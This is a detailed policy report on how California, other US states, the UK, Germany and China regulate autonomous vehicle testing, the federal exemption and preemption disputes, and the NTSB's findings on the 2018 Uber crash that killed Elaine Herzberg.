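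The DMV had published its defence of the rules before the suit. Its director, Steve Gordon, said in April that they would support the industry's growth while improving safety, transparency and accountability. The department explained in its statement of reasons that it kept the limits on slow local roads because neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres are complex places to drive. It expects to catch other problems through safety cases, regular data reports and its power to demand information after an incident. These arguments address safety, but the union also has its members' jobs to protect, and a requirement for a million test miles only delays driverless trucks.

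### From draft to final rules

The DMV published its first draft on April 25, 2025. According to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, carmakers, technology companies, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies attended a hearing in San Francisco that June. The department revised the text in December and again in January 2026, and took comments each time.

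Many of the revisions followed objections from the industry. California DMV lists these among them:

- Companies no longer have to report every disengagement, only those in response to a system failure.
- Staff who advise a car remotely, without driving it, do not need individual permits.
- Companies do not have to send in a revised safety case within ten days of each material change.
- Truck companies do not have to submit every route they will use.
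- Companies review their plans for police and fire crews yearly, where the draft had required quarterly reviews.

The department also dropped a requirement that the software identify every agency's emergency vehicles. Under the final rule, companies must instead certify that their systems respond to emergency vehicles as traffic law requires. After makers of cars without steering wheels objected, the department also changed a requirement for access to controls that let firefighters move a car by hand. The April announcement still lists this access as a requirement, but the adopted text requires it only if the car has such controls.

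Commenters complained that California's safety case goes beyond the definition in UL 4600, an industry standard for judging the safety of autonomous products, but Covington reports that the DMV rejected the objection. The DMV also kept the right to show safety cases to outside experts, whom it requires by contract to keep them confidential. Transit agencies and disability advocates, along with shuttle makers, had asked for the rule on small buses.

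### Slow and prescriptive, or too weak

The companies' main remaining complaint is about delay. Each of the seven listed changes needs a new application, and Covington advises manufacturers to plan for the wait. To extend a deployed service to a neighbouring suburb, the Sacramento company would have to complete 25,000 more test miles, produce a new safety case and wait for an uncertain time. Covington also warns that some of the rules, such as the requirement for a cabin light showing that the software is driving, may intrude on NHTSA's authority over vehicle design.

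Companies that had no access to California before tend to be less critical of the rules. Kodiak said they brought regulatory clarity while preserving oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Waymo, which already had a large service in the state, said only that it was reviewing the rules.

Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, another law firm's summary, notes that no other state requires a set number of test miles for a permit. The firm contrasts this requirement with the far longer distances needed to demonstrate safety statistically. A company can cite that gap to argue that the 50,000-mile requirement is an arbitrary delay, while a critic who thinks the rules too lax can cite it to argue that the state knows little about a vehicle's safety when it lets the safety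 driver leave.

The rules give such a critic other grounds for objection. The company judges for itself whether its cars are ready for the road, the city has no veto, no failure rate is automatically too high, and a large change to the software needs no new permit. A defender could reply that nobody has agreed on the right failure rate, and that a fixed limit would tempt companies to collect their miles on easy roads. Leaving the judgement to officials lets them refuse a company that has met every numerical requirement but whose cars drive badly. How well this works depends on whether the DMV has enough skilled staff to find the weak points in a safety case the company's engineers wrote.

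Congress could take away much of that judgement. Sidley describes a pending federal bill, the SELF-DRIVE Act, that would bar states from restricting the introduction of an automated driving system into interstate commerce if its manufacturer has developed a safety case. California's mileage requirement would be an obvious candidate for preemption, since it holds back companies that have already written a safety case.

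## How other governments allow testing

The company with ten electric cars would have had an easier start in Phoenix than in Sacramento, because Arizona does not require a testing permit, safety case or minimum mileage. In New York it would have needed a person in the car during tests, and in Beijing officials would have chosen its test streets.

### Arizona

Governor Doug Ducey allowed AV testing on Arizona's roads by executive order in 2015. A second order, in 2018, set conditions for cars without a human driver, and the legislature passed a statute with similar conditions in 2021.

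In Arizona, a company may test with a licensed driver in the car once it has registered and insured the vehicle. To test without a driver, it must send the Arizona Department of Transportation a written statement that the car meets federal standards or has an exemption, can obey traffic law, and will stop safely if the software can no longer drive. It must also give the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for how police officers should deal with the car.

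Arizona's transportation department does not test the car or judge the evidence behind the company's statement. The company does not have to consult residents or city councils, or mark its cars. Waymo built its first driverless taxi service under these light rules, and Uber was testing under them when its car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. The state had no procedure for checking beforehand whether a company was careful.

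### Texas before and after its 2025 law

Until 2026, Texas required even less. Under a 2017 law, a company could run a driverless vehicle without applying to anyone, as long as the vehicle could obey traffic law, carried a recording device, complied with federal law, and was registered and insured.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* changed this in 2025. According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, companies have needed a state authorisation since May 28, 2026 to carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. An applicant states in writing that the old conditions are met and that the vehicle can bring itself to a stable stop if its driving system fails, which is a new condition. The applicant also certifies that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for police, fire and ambulance crews.

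The authorisation is free and has no expiry date. Under the statute, the department "shall approve" an application once it has verified that the application is complete. Officials therefore cannot reject a complete application over doubts about the company's software. Running a commercial driverless service without authorisation is a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence.

The new duty does not depend on whether the company is testing. A company with a safety driver in the cab needs no authorisation, even if its software is new. The statute, read literally, also does not cover a driverless car on an empty test run, because the car is transporting nothing. However, one sentence on the department's website describes the duty more broadly, as applying to companies before they operate vehicles under automated control.

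Texas cities may not regulate AVs. State agencies may, but their rules may not discriminate against AVs relative to other vehicles. The public's formal role begins after the cars are on the road, when people can file complaints through an online process that the Texas DMV announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The department says it is unlikely to act on a complaint unless it involves a danger of serious injury or death.

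The AV statute requires no marking. A company's plan for emergency crews must explain how to tell that the software is driving, but pedestrians get no such explanation.

### New York

Since 1971 New York has required drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel, which by itself would rule out most AV testing. In 2017 the legislature made a temporary exception for tests approved by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The company must carry $5 million of insurance and keep a licensed person in the vehicle throughout the test.

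The 2017 version also put every test under the direct supervision of the state police. Legislators later let the police superintendent decide how to supervise tests, and required a plan for how officers should deal with the vehicles. The exception expires unless legislators renew it, and their 2024 extension ran for only two years.

New York City has required its own testing permit since 2021. In August 2025 it gave Waymo the first one, for up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn, each with a trained specialist at the wheel. The permit requirement lets the city refuse a test that the state has approved, which no city in Texas can do.

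In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but she dropped the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Companies complain that a temporary law makes it hard to justify investment, but an expiry date also forces legislators to reconsider the law.

### The United Kingdom

A company can test an AV on British roads without a permit. It needs a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or operator who is ready and able to take control. That person may be outside the vehicle.

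The government's code of practice on trials also advises companies to talk to local road authorities and emergency services beforehand, and to publish a short version of their safety case. Ignoring the code is not an offence in itself, but it may count against a company in court after a crash.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a full approval system, which the government expects to bring into force in the second half of 2027. Approved vehicles will have to drive as safely as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also creates a separate permit for passenger services. In June 2025 ministers said they would open that scheme early, in spring 2026, so that companies could pilot driverless taxis and buses.

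Ministers may not grant one of these passenger permits for a taxi-like service unless the local taxi licensing authority consents, which in London is Transport for London. For a bus-like service, they need the consent of any local body that franchises buses. They must also consult the emergency services and the authorities in charge of the roads.

Local authorities have this veto only over services that carry passengers. A company that drives an empty test car past a school every morning does not need the council's consent, although the code advises it to contact the council. The risk to people on the pavement may be the same in both cases. The veto comes from older taxi and bus law, which protects passengers and manages local transport, and Parliament did not design it to protect bystanders.

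### Germany

Germany decides on tests nationally. Under section 1i of its Road Traffic Act, a company needs a testing permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). The company describes the system and how it will keep the tests safe. Test vehicles may be used only for testing, and the KBA can attach conditions at any time.

Someone must monitor the vehicle throughout the test. If the software still needs a driver to take over, the person monitoring it sits at the wheel. If the software is designed to work without a driver, a technical supervisor must be on site. A company therefore cannot test on public roads with only a remote operator.

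Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) consults the government of the affected federal state before it decides whether to permit a test. The testing provision gives municipalities and residents no role in the process and does not require test vehicles to be marked.

Under a 2021 German law, a company that has finished testing can apply for regular driverless operation. Germany allowed this before the EU adopted its own approval rules. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, and then a state authority approves the area where it will run. Authorities therefore examine local conditions more closely when a service opens than during testing, when the software is least mature.

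### China

In China, three national ministries issued rules in 2021 that leave it to provincial and city governments to choose the test roads, publish a list of them and approve each company.

In China, a company must first test its vehicles on closed ground and have an approved outside body check their automated functions. It must also insure each vehicle for at least 5 million yuan, about $700,000. The police then issue temporary number plates. Before carrying passengers or goods, the company must complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of road testing in the area, with no traffic offences and no crash for which it was at fault. The required distance is a small fraction of California's 50,000 miles, though California sets no crash limit and doesn't require an outside examiner.

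In a demonstration zone in its southeastern suburbs, Beijing first let companies move the safety operator from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back seat, and finally out of the car. A city regulation has governed autonomous vehicles throughout Beijing since April 2025.

A permit from the city of Beijing does not allow a company to test in Wuhan or Shenzhen, which have their own regulations. City governments can therefore control how many cars are tested on their roads and where, but the national rules do not require officials to ask residents before deciding.

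China also requires test vehicles to carry conspicuous words on the bodywork, such as "autonomous driving road test", to alert other road users. The words must not disturb normal traffic.

### Marking and local consultation compared

| | Who decides | What the company must show | Person aboard | Local say | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | The company, after filing a statement with the state | Written statement and police plan | Not required | None | Not required |
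| Texas | State DMV, for commercial driverless trips | Written statement and emergency plan | Not required | None; cities may not regulate | Not required |
| New York | State DMV, and the city in New York City | Insurance and police plan | Required | New York City issues its own permit | Not required |
| UK, trials | The company, following a code | Roadworthy vehicle and insurance | Not required, but someone must be able to take over | The code advises contact | Not required |
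| UK, passenger services | Ministers | Application for a permit | Depends on the permit | Local consent required | Not required |
| Germany | National authority (KBA) | Description of the system and safety measures | Driver in the car or supervisor on site | Federal state consulted | Not required |
| China (Beijing) | City officials | Closed-track results and insurance | Depends on the stage | The city decides | Required |

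Marking test cars is cheap and gives bystanders some chance to protect themselves, since a cyclist can leave more room and a parent can hold a child back. Nevada gave Google's test car a red licence plate in 2012 for much the same reason.

One objection to marking is that people behave differently around a marked test car. Some may step out to see whether it stops, or cut in front because they expect it to give way. That could create danger and would spoil the data on how the software handles ordinary traffic. The objection is weaker for Waymo, whose cars are already easy to recognise by their rooftop sensors. A legal duty to mark would make the most difference for Teslas running test software, which can look like any other Tesla.

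Of the governments compared here, only New York and the United Kingdom let a local body veto a company that the higher government is willing to approve, and the British veto does not cover ordinary tests.

### Federal exemptions and the Zoox approval

A company that wants to leave out the steering wheel and pedals needs federal permission wherever in the United States it tests. NHTSA can grant an exemption for research and demonstration, or one under a regulation called Part 555 that allows commercial use for two or three years.

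Zoox, which Amazon owns, at first sought no exemption from federal safety standards. Its vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other and no driving controls, but the company certified that the vehicle met all the standards. NHTSA investigated, inspected two of the vehicles and in December 2024 sent Zoox a report listing several apparent breaches. In April 2025 NHTSA opened its demonstration exemption programme to American-built vehicles. Zoox applied that June and received an exemption on August 4. One condition was that Zoox cover or remove every statement that the vehicle complied with the standards.

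Zoox could then carry passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco as part of its testing. To charge them, it needed a commercial exemption, which NHTSA granted on July 30, 2026. NHTSA (2026) found that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard, which is one of four legal grounds for such an exemption. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those for wipers, rear visibility and brakes, and runs until July 31, 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years.

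Most of these standards concern equipment, so finding the vehicle equally safe did not establish whether its software drives well. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said in an interview published by Carrier Management (2026) that the vehicle's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving would "operate appropriately".

NHTSA dealt with the driving through conditions. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, describes them:

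- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not run in adverse weather or carry children under eight on their own.
- Zoox must tell the agency about major software and hardware releases and report regularly on how the vehicles behave.
- Zoox must be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger.

Carrier Management adds that Zoox must keep its remote operators in the United States, publish maps of where its vehicles run, and not sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA can widen or narrow what it allows through a series of "operational authorizations" as the technology develops.

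This is the closest the federal government has come to licensing a driver, but it applies to Zoox because the vehicle lacks a brake pedal. A company that puts equally untested software into an ordinary car with a steering wheel needs no exemption, so NHTSA has no opportunity to impose conditions on its driving.

The exemption does not replace state permission. Zoox still needs state and local approvals before it can charge for rides.

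NHTSA also hopes to make these exemptions unnecessary. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, lists the equipment standards the agency is rewriting for vehicles without human drivers and describes a new three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance standards for automated systems. Morrison expects the first performance standard by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The equipment rules may well be ready sooner. If so, companies could for a time sell cars without controls and not have to meet either an exemption's conditions or a federal performance standard.

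### The Cybercab investigation

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began a commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, two-seat cars built without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It had no exemption from federal standards and told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all that applied, an approach Zoox had abandoned.

NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. In the opening record, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 vehicles, which it describes as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls. One question is how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply to the car.

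The braking standard requires that brakes "be activated by means of a foot control", as Rivers (2026) pointed out in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Tesla could argue that this requirement is not "applicable" to a car without a driver. But if a manufacturer could make a requirement inapplicable by leaving out the part it concerns, few companies would need an exemption. NHTSA said that the existing standards remain in force until it has finished rewriting them.

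The agency followed up on September 10 with 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. Among other things, it asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. Rivers notes that doing so could conflict with a rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, was given until October 30, and responded. The public version of its answer is a single sentence stating that the whole file is confidential business information.

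If Tesla's reading prevails, it can build Cybercabs without the 2,500-a-year limit or the other conditions that Zoox accepted. If NHTSA rejects it, the decision will also affect Texas, because every company with a state authorisation there has stated that its vehicles comply with federal standards. Austin cannot set its own conditions, so the federal inquiry is the main check on whether a car of this design should be on the city's streets.

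### The dispute over preemption

Preemption means that a higher government bars a lower one from making rules. Texas has done this to its cities. Federal law does it to the states for vehicle equipment: where a federal standard exists, a state may not set its own unless the two are identical. No federal standard covers driving software, so states can regulate it for now. Once NHTSA adopts one, it could displace some state rules even if Congress does nothing.

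The case for a single national rule is easiest to make for trucks. A driverless truck going from Dallas to Los Angeles starts in Texas, which requires a written statement, and ends in California, which requires a million test miles before deployment. Rep. Vince Fong's office (2026) calls the present rules "a confusing patchwork" that holds the United States back while other countries bring autonomous trucks into their supply chains. The trucks use the same software in every state, so 50 separate reviews would repeat much of the work, and few state motor vehicle departments employ engineers who can assess the software.

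Supporters also argue that delay leads to preventable deaths. In Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), Representative Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee that handles the main bill, said AVs could save lives by reducing human error. Waymo's record gives this argument some support. But a national rule would also admit companies with no comparable record, and delaying them for a few months would do far less harm to safety.

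The strongest reason for state and local control is that the federal government has little to replace it with. Preemption usually replaces many state and local standards with a single federal one, but here it could leave no standard in force until NHTSA finishes its work. In testimony to Congress, Brooks (2026), of the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, called some of the proposals gifts to industry that would eliminate state and local laws protecting road users.

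Cities also have problems that a national regulator learns about late or never. San Francisco's fire crews were dealing with stalled robotaxis well before NHTSA wrote to the industry about them. City officials know which junctions flood and which streets close for the school run, though they usually lack the expertise to judge the software.

A federal law could set minimum standards and let states require more. Local officials do not oppose such a law. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that the city's leaders backed a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin for national standards to keep AVs from impeding emergency crews. Companies also want federal law to cap what states can require, because a minimum alone would leave California's mileage requirements in place.

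### The bills in Congress

By mid-November 2026 Congress had passed neither of the two main bills. The SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390, covers AVs in general. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026) would update federal safety requirements for automated driving. According to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, a safety case would protect a system from state laws that block its manufacture or sale. States would also lose some power to demand crash data from manufacturers. The bill would let a company temporarily disable driver controls while the software is driving, which bears on the question NHTSA has put to Tesla.

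States would keep their authority over traffic, registration, inspection, insurance and consumer protection, and injured people could still sue. That division could lead to lawsuits. For example, California could argue that its test-mile requirement regulates the use of its roads, and a company could answer that the requirement blocks sales. The effect would also depend on whether a federal official has to review the safety case. If the company only had to write one, a document that nobody outside the company had examined could override a state's review.

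A House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on February 10. Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted no, but predicted that the parties would eventually agree (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Unions opposed the bill, and an industry group that represents Waymo lobbied for it. CongressDocket, which tracks votes, lists no later step for the bill, although the full committee approved a separate Motor Vehicle Modernization Act by 48 to 1.

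The truck rules have gone further, as part of the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a bill to fund roads and transit. The House transportation committee approved the bill 62 to 2 on May 22. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the truck provisions as the first federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles. Despite the paper's title, the full House had not voted on the bill.

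According to Baker Donelson's summary, the draft bill would require a truck manufacturer to demonstrate that its truck is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. The manufacturer's safety case would describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain, the testing methods and the defences against hacking, and explain how the truck detects vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. This is a tougher standard than Texas applies, so the bill could mean more scrutiny of driverless trucks there.

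California's rules for driverless commercial vehicles could have less effect if Congress overrides them. Jacobin's *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026) reports that, after months of industry lobbying, lawmakers added a provision to a must-pass funding bill that would stop states from writing their own safety rules for these vehicles, including trucks and buses. To block the AV provisions, members who dislike them would have to vote against money for their own districts' roads.

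The existing highway law was due to expire on September 30. In July, Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap* that Senator Shelley Moore Capito planned to extend it to December 11 while negotiations continued. In November, Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, the Democrat in line to lead the House transportation committee, had resisted calls for a different bill. Aued (2026) noted in *Thursday's Headlines Take On the Status Quo* that Larsen would take over in about six weeks and still supported the Republicans' version.

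Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Larsen's support makes it likely that the truck provisions would return.

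## The people who supervise a test vehicle

Arizona, Texas and California all have less strict requirements for a company while somebody sits in the driver's seat. These rules are based on the assumption that unfinished software is tolerable because a trained person will notice its dangerous mistakes and correct them in time.

To prevent a crash when the software fails, the person supervising a test vehicle has to be watching the road, see the hazard, realise that the software will not deal with it, and brake or steer early enough. All of this may have to happen within two or three seconds, after hours in which nothing went wrong.

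### Safety drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants

California's 2026 rules divide supervision among three jobs.

| | Safety driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | In the driver's seat | Away from the driver's seat | Away from the driver's seat |
| Task | Watches the road and takes over at once if needed | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time | Gives the software information, advice or a new goal |
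| State permit | Required | Required | Not required |
| Driving record | Three years' licence, almost no violations | Same as a safety driver | Valid licence |
| Training | Company course | Company certifies the person for each driving task | Company certifies the person for each type of request |

Suppose a test car stops behind a delivery van that is blocking its lane. A safety driver would take the wheel and go around. A remote driver would do the same from a desk, using the car's cameras. A remote assistant would confirm that the car may cross the centre line, and the software would steer.

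A company that uses remote drivers must tell the California DMV which tasks they may perform and how it will keep fatigue from causing errors. A company that uses remote assistants must explain how it decides how many to have available at a given time. Both kinds of remote staff must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop and keep it stopped.

An assistant must also be able to make the car move as a police officer or firefighter directs, which comes close to driving it. Sidley links the new standards for remote staff partly to a U.S. Senate hearing that drew attention to workers abroad supporting American robotaxis. But the rule on assistants does not specify which country must issue the licence or where the assistant must work.

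Safety drivers must also obey traffic law even while the software is driving, except where safety requires otherwise, so an employee can break the law because of something the software did.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the first crash in which a car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws mainly on the car's recordings.

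The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, it was on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe, Arizona, with one safety driver aboard. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes. Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, where the speed limit was 45 mph. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

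The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet. At the speed the car was traveling, the brakes could have stopped it in 2.1 seconds. But the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road.

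| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
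| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had designed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, so that it could check whether the hazard was real and the safety driver could take over. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not warn the safety driver when that second began.

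At 0.2 seconds before impact, the system was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Braking could not do that, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The safety driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died at the scene.

### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

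The Volvo came from the factory with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Uber broke no federal standard, because none required cars to have emergency braking.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With the factory system on, the car avoided a collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

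After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority. The two systems could then run together, so the conflict could have been solved before the crash. Millar and Heppner use the case to argue that anyone testing such technology in public should leave existing safeguards in place.

### The safety driver's attention

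An inward-facing camera recorded the safety driver, who had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so, and her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's records show no activity at that point.

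Footage from the car makes the road look very dark, and Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the collision. But the NTSB found that the streetlights lit the road well enough. In a police reconstruction, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The car had been coming out of a curve, so even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg at once. The NTSB still estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

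The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the 2018 Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement.

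### Uber's safety culture

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

Uber banned safety drivers from using phones and had cameras that could show whether they complied. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 safety drivers using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the safety driver in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

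Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car had carried two people. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, saying this allowed it to run more test vehicles. Fortune (2019) pointed out that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. A second person could have spotted Herzberg, and the operator would have found it much harder to watch television next to a colleague.

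Uber also had reason to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. It trained safety drivers with dummies that crossed in such places, and the drivers said they routinely met real people doing the same. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, yet the company had not made its software expect people to cross outside crosswalks. If each trip covered the whole loop, the cars had driven 560,000 miles, more than 11 times what California now requires before a company can take the safety driver out of a car. California's reviewers would also have had a safety case to question, whereas Arizona did not require even a written statement from Uber, because its cars carried safety drivers. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

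### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot impose them. It made six recommendations.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require every company testing an automated driving system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Submission is still voluntary |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments, including how companies monitor safety drivers | No mandatory evaluation; a voluntary programme proposed in 2024 has stalled |
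| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive safety drivers | No application for cars with a safety driver |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | No testing permit exists |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures | States still differ widely |
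| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system, then due by 2024 | Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell the unit to Aurora |

In December 2019 the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied in March 2020. At the time of the crash report, 16 companies had submitted voluntary self-assessments and 62 held California testing permits.

The recommendations asked for less than a pass mark for software. The lack of data and metrics for comprehensive standards is a good reason not to set one, but an official can find out whether a company has a second person in the car, or reviews its camera footage, without knowing how to score the software's perception. Similarly, the NTSB acknowledged that standards for finished systems would be difficult to write but argued that a framework for testing was attainable.

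The NTSB was not opposed to automation, and told the Senate that the technology could reduce road deaths significantly.

### Who was charged

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The following year they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB does not assign blame, so its findings did not decide guilt. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

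The case against the safety driver was strong. Her main job was to watch the road, and she had broken an explicit rule. But she had no say in the decisions to turn off the Volvo's braking, delay the software's own braking or remove the second person. Prosecuting safety drivers may discourage them from using phones, but it gives companies little reason to change decisions like these.

### How attention fades

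The NTSB described the safety driver's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, usually because it seldom fails. Complacency is compatible with a deliberate choice to stream a television show, because a person is more likely to take such a risk when the system seems to be working well. The agency itself called her longest glance down, which lasted 26.5 seconds, deliberate. She had completed the loop 73 times with the software driving, and on the night of the crash she had gone 19 minutes without needing to respond to the tablet.

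The agency cites studies of complacency in aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring, and concludes that "humans are very poor at this task". In one of these studies, a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants performed flight-simulation tasks while an automated system looked for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, participants missed far more of the system's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. Participants detected failures well when monitoring was their only task.

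A laboratory task is much shorter and simpler than a shift in a test car, but the result suggests that Uber was wrong to give its safety drivers a second job. Other research cited by the agency found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Safety drivers may therefore become less dependable as the software improves.

Suppose software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the safety driver misses one in 100. Bystanders then face one uncorrected mistake every 100,000 miles. If the software improves to one mistake every 10,000 miles but the safety driver now misses one in ten, bystanders are no safer. A company therefore cannot count an improvement in its software as an equal improvement in safety. The true figures are hard to establish, and how often supervision fails cannot be determined from a single crash.

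An alert helps only if it comes early enough for the safety driver to act. Earlier on the Tempe trip, the driver took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. A warning three seconds before the car hit Herzberg might have been enough, but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Without an alert, a safety driver must judge whether the car is about to brake by itself, and the longer the driver waits, the less distance the car has to stop.

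Lower speeds give the safety driver more time to react. With the braking force that police measured in Tempe, a car needs about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph and about 23 feet from 25 mph, not counting the distance it travels while the driver reacts. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the safety driver looked away for several seconds. The system could not detect whether the driver understood what they saw.

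California's rules on safety drivers require neither a second person nor a camera to monitor the driver, and they limit working hours only for trucks. A company can describe such measures in its safety case, and the DMV can ask about them. But a company with one unmonitored person in each car could still meet the written requirements for safety drivers.

### Testing with nobody aboard

According to the California Assembly (2026), the DMV first permitted driverless testing on April 2, 2018, 15 days after Herzberg's death. In a driverless test, the software, rather than a safety driver, must bring the car to a safe stop when it cannot continue.

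Remote staff cannot do the rest of the safety driver's job. The California DMV requires companies to monitor each car's condition and communication link continuously and to have a backup network, but it does not require a person to watch the road through each car's cameras. Police and fire crews must be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds. That is fast enough to help when a car blocks a fire engine, but too slow to prevent a crash like the one involving Herzberg, whom Uber's software first detected less than six seconds before impact. Even a remote driver watching at that moment would have faced a delay in the video and control signals, which companies must report in their safety cases.

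Remote help can also fail for many cars at once. In December 2025, Waymo cars blocked intersections in San Francisco during a power cut (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Waymo said that its cars could treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that a sudden rise in requests had created a backlog. An operator needs enough remote staff to handle peak demand, which may come when phone networks are also under strain.

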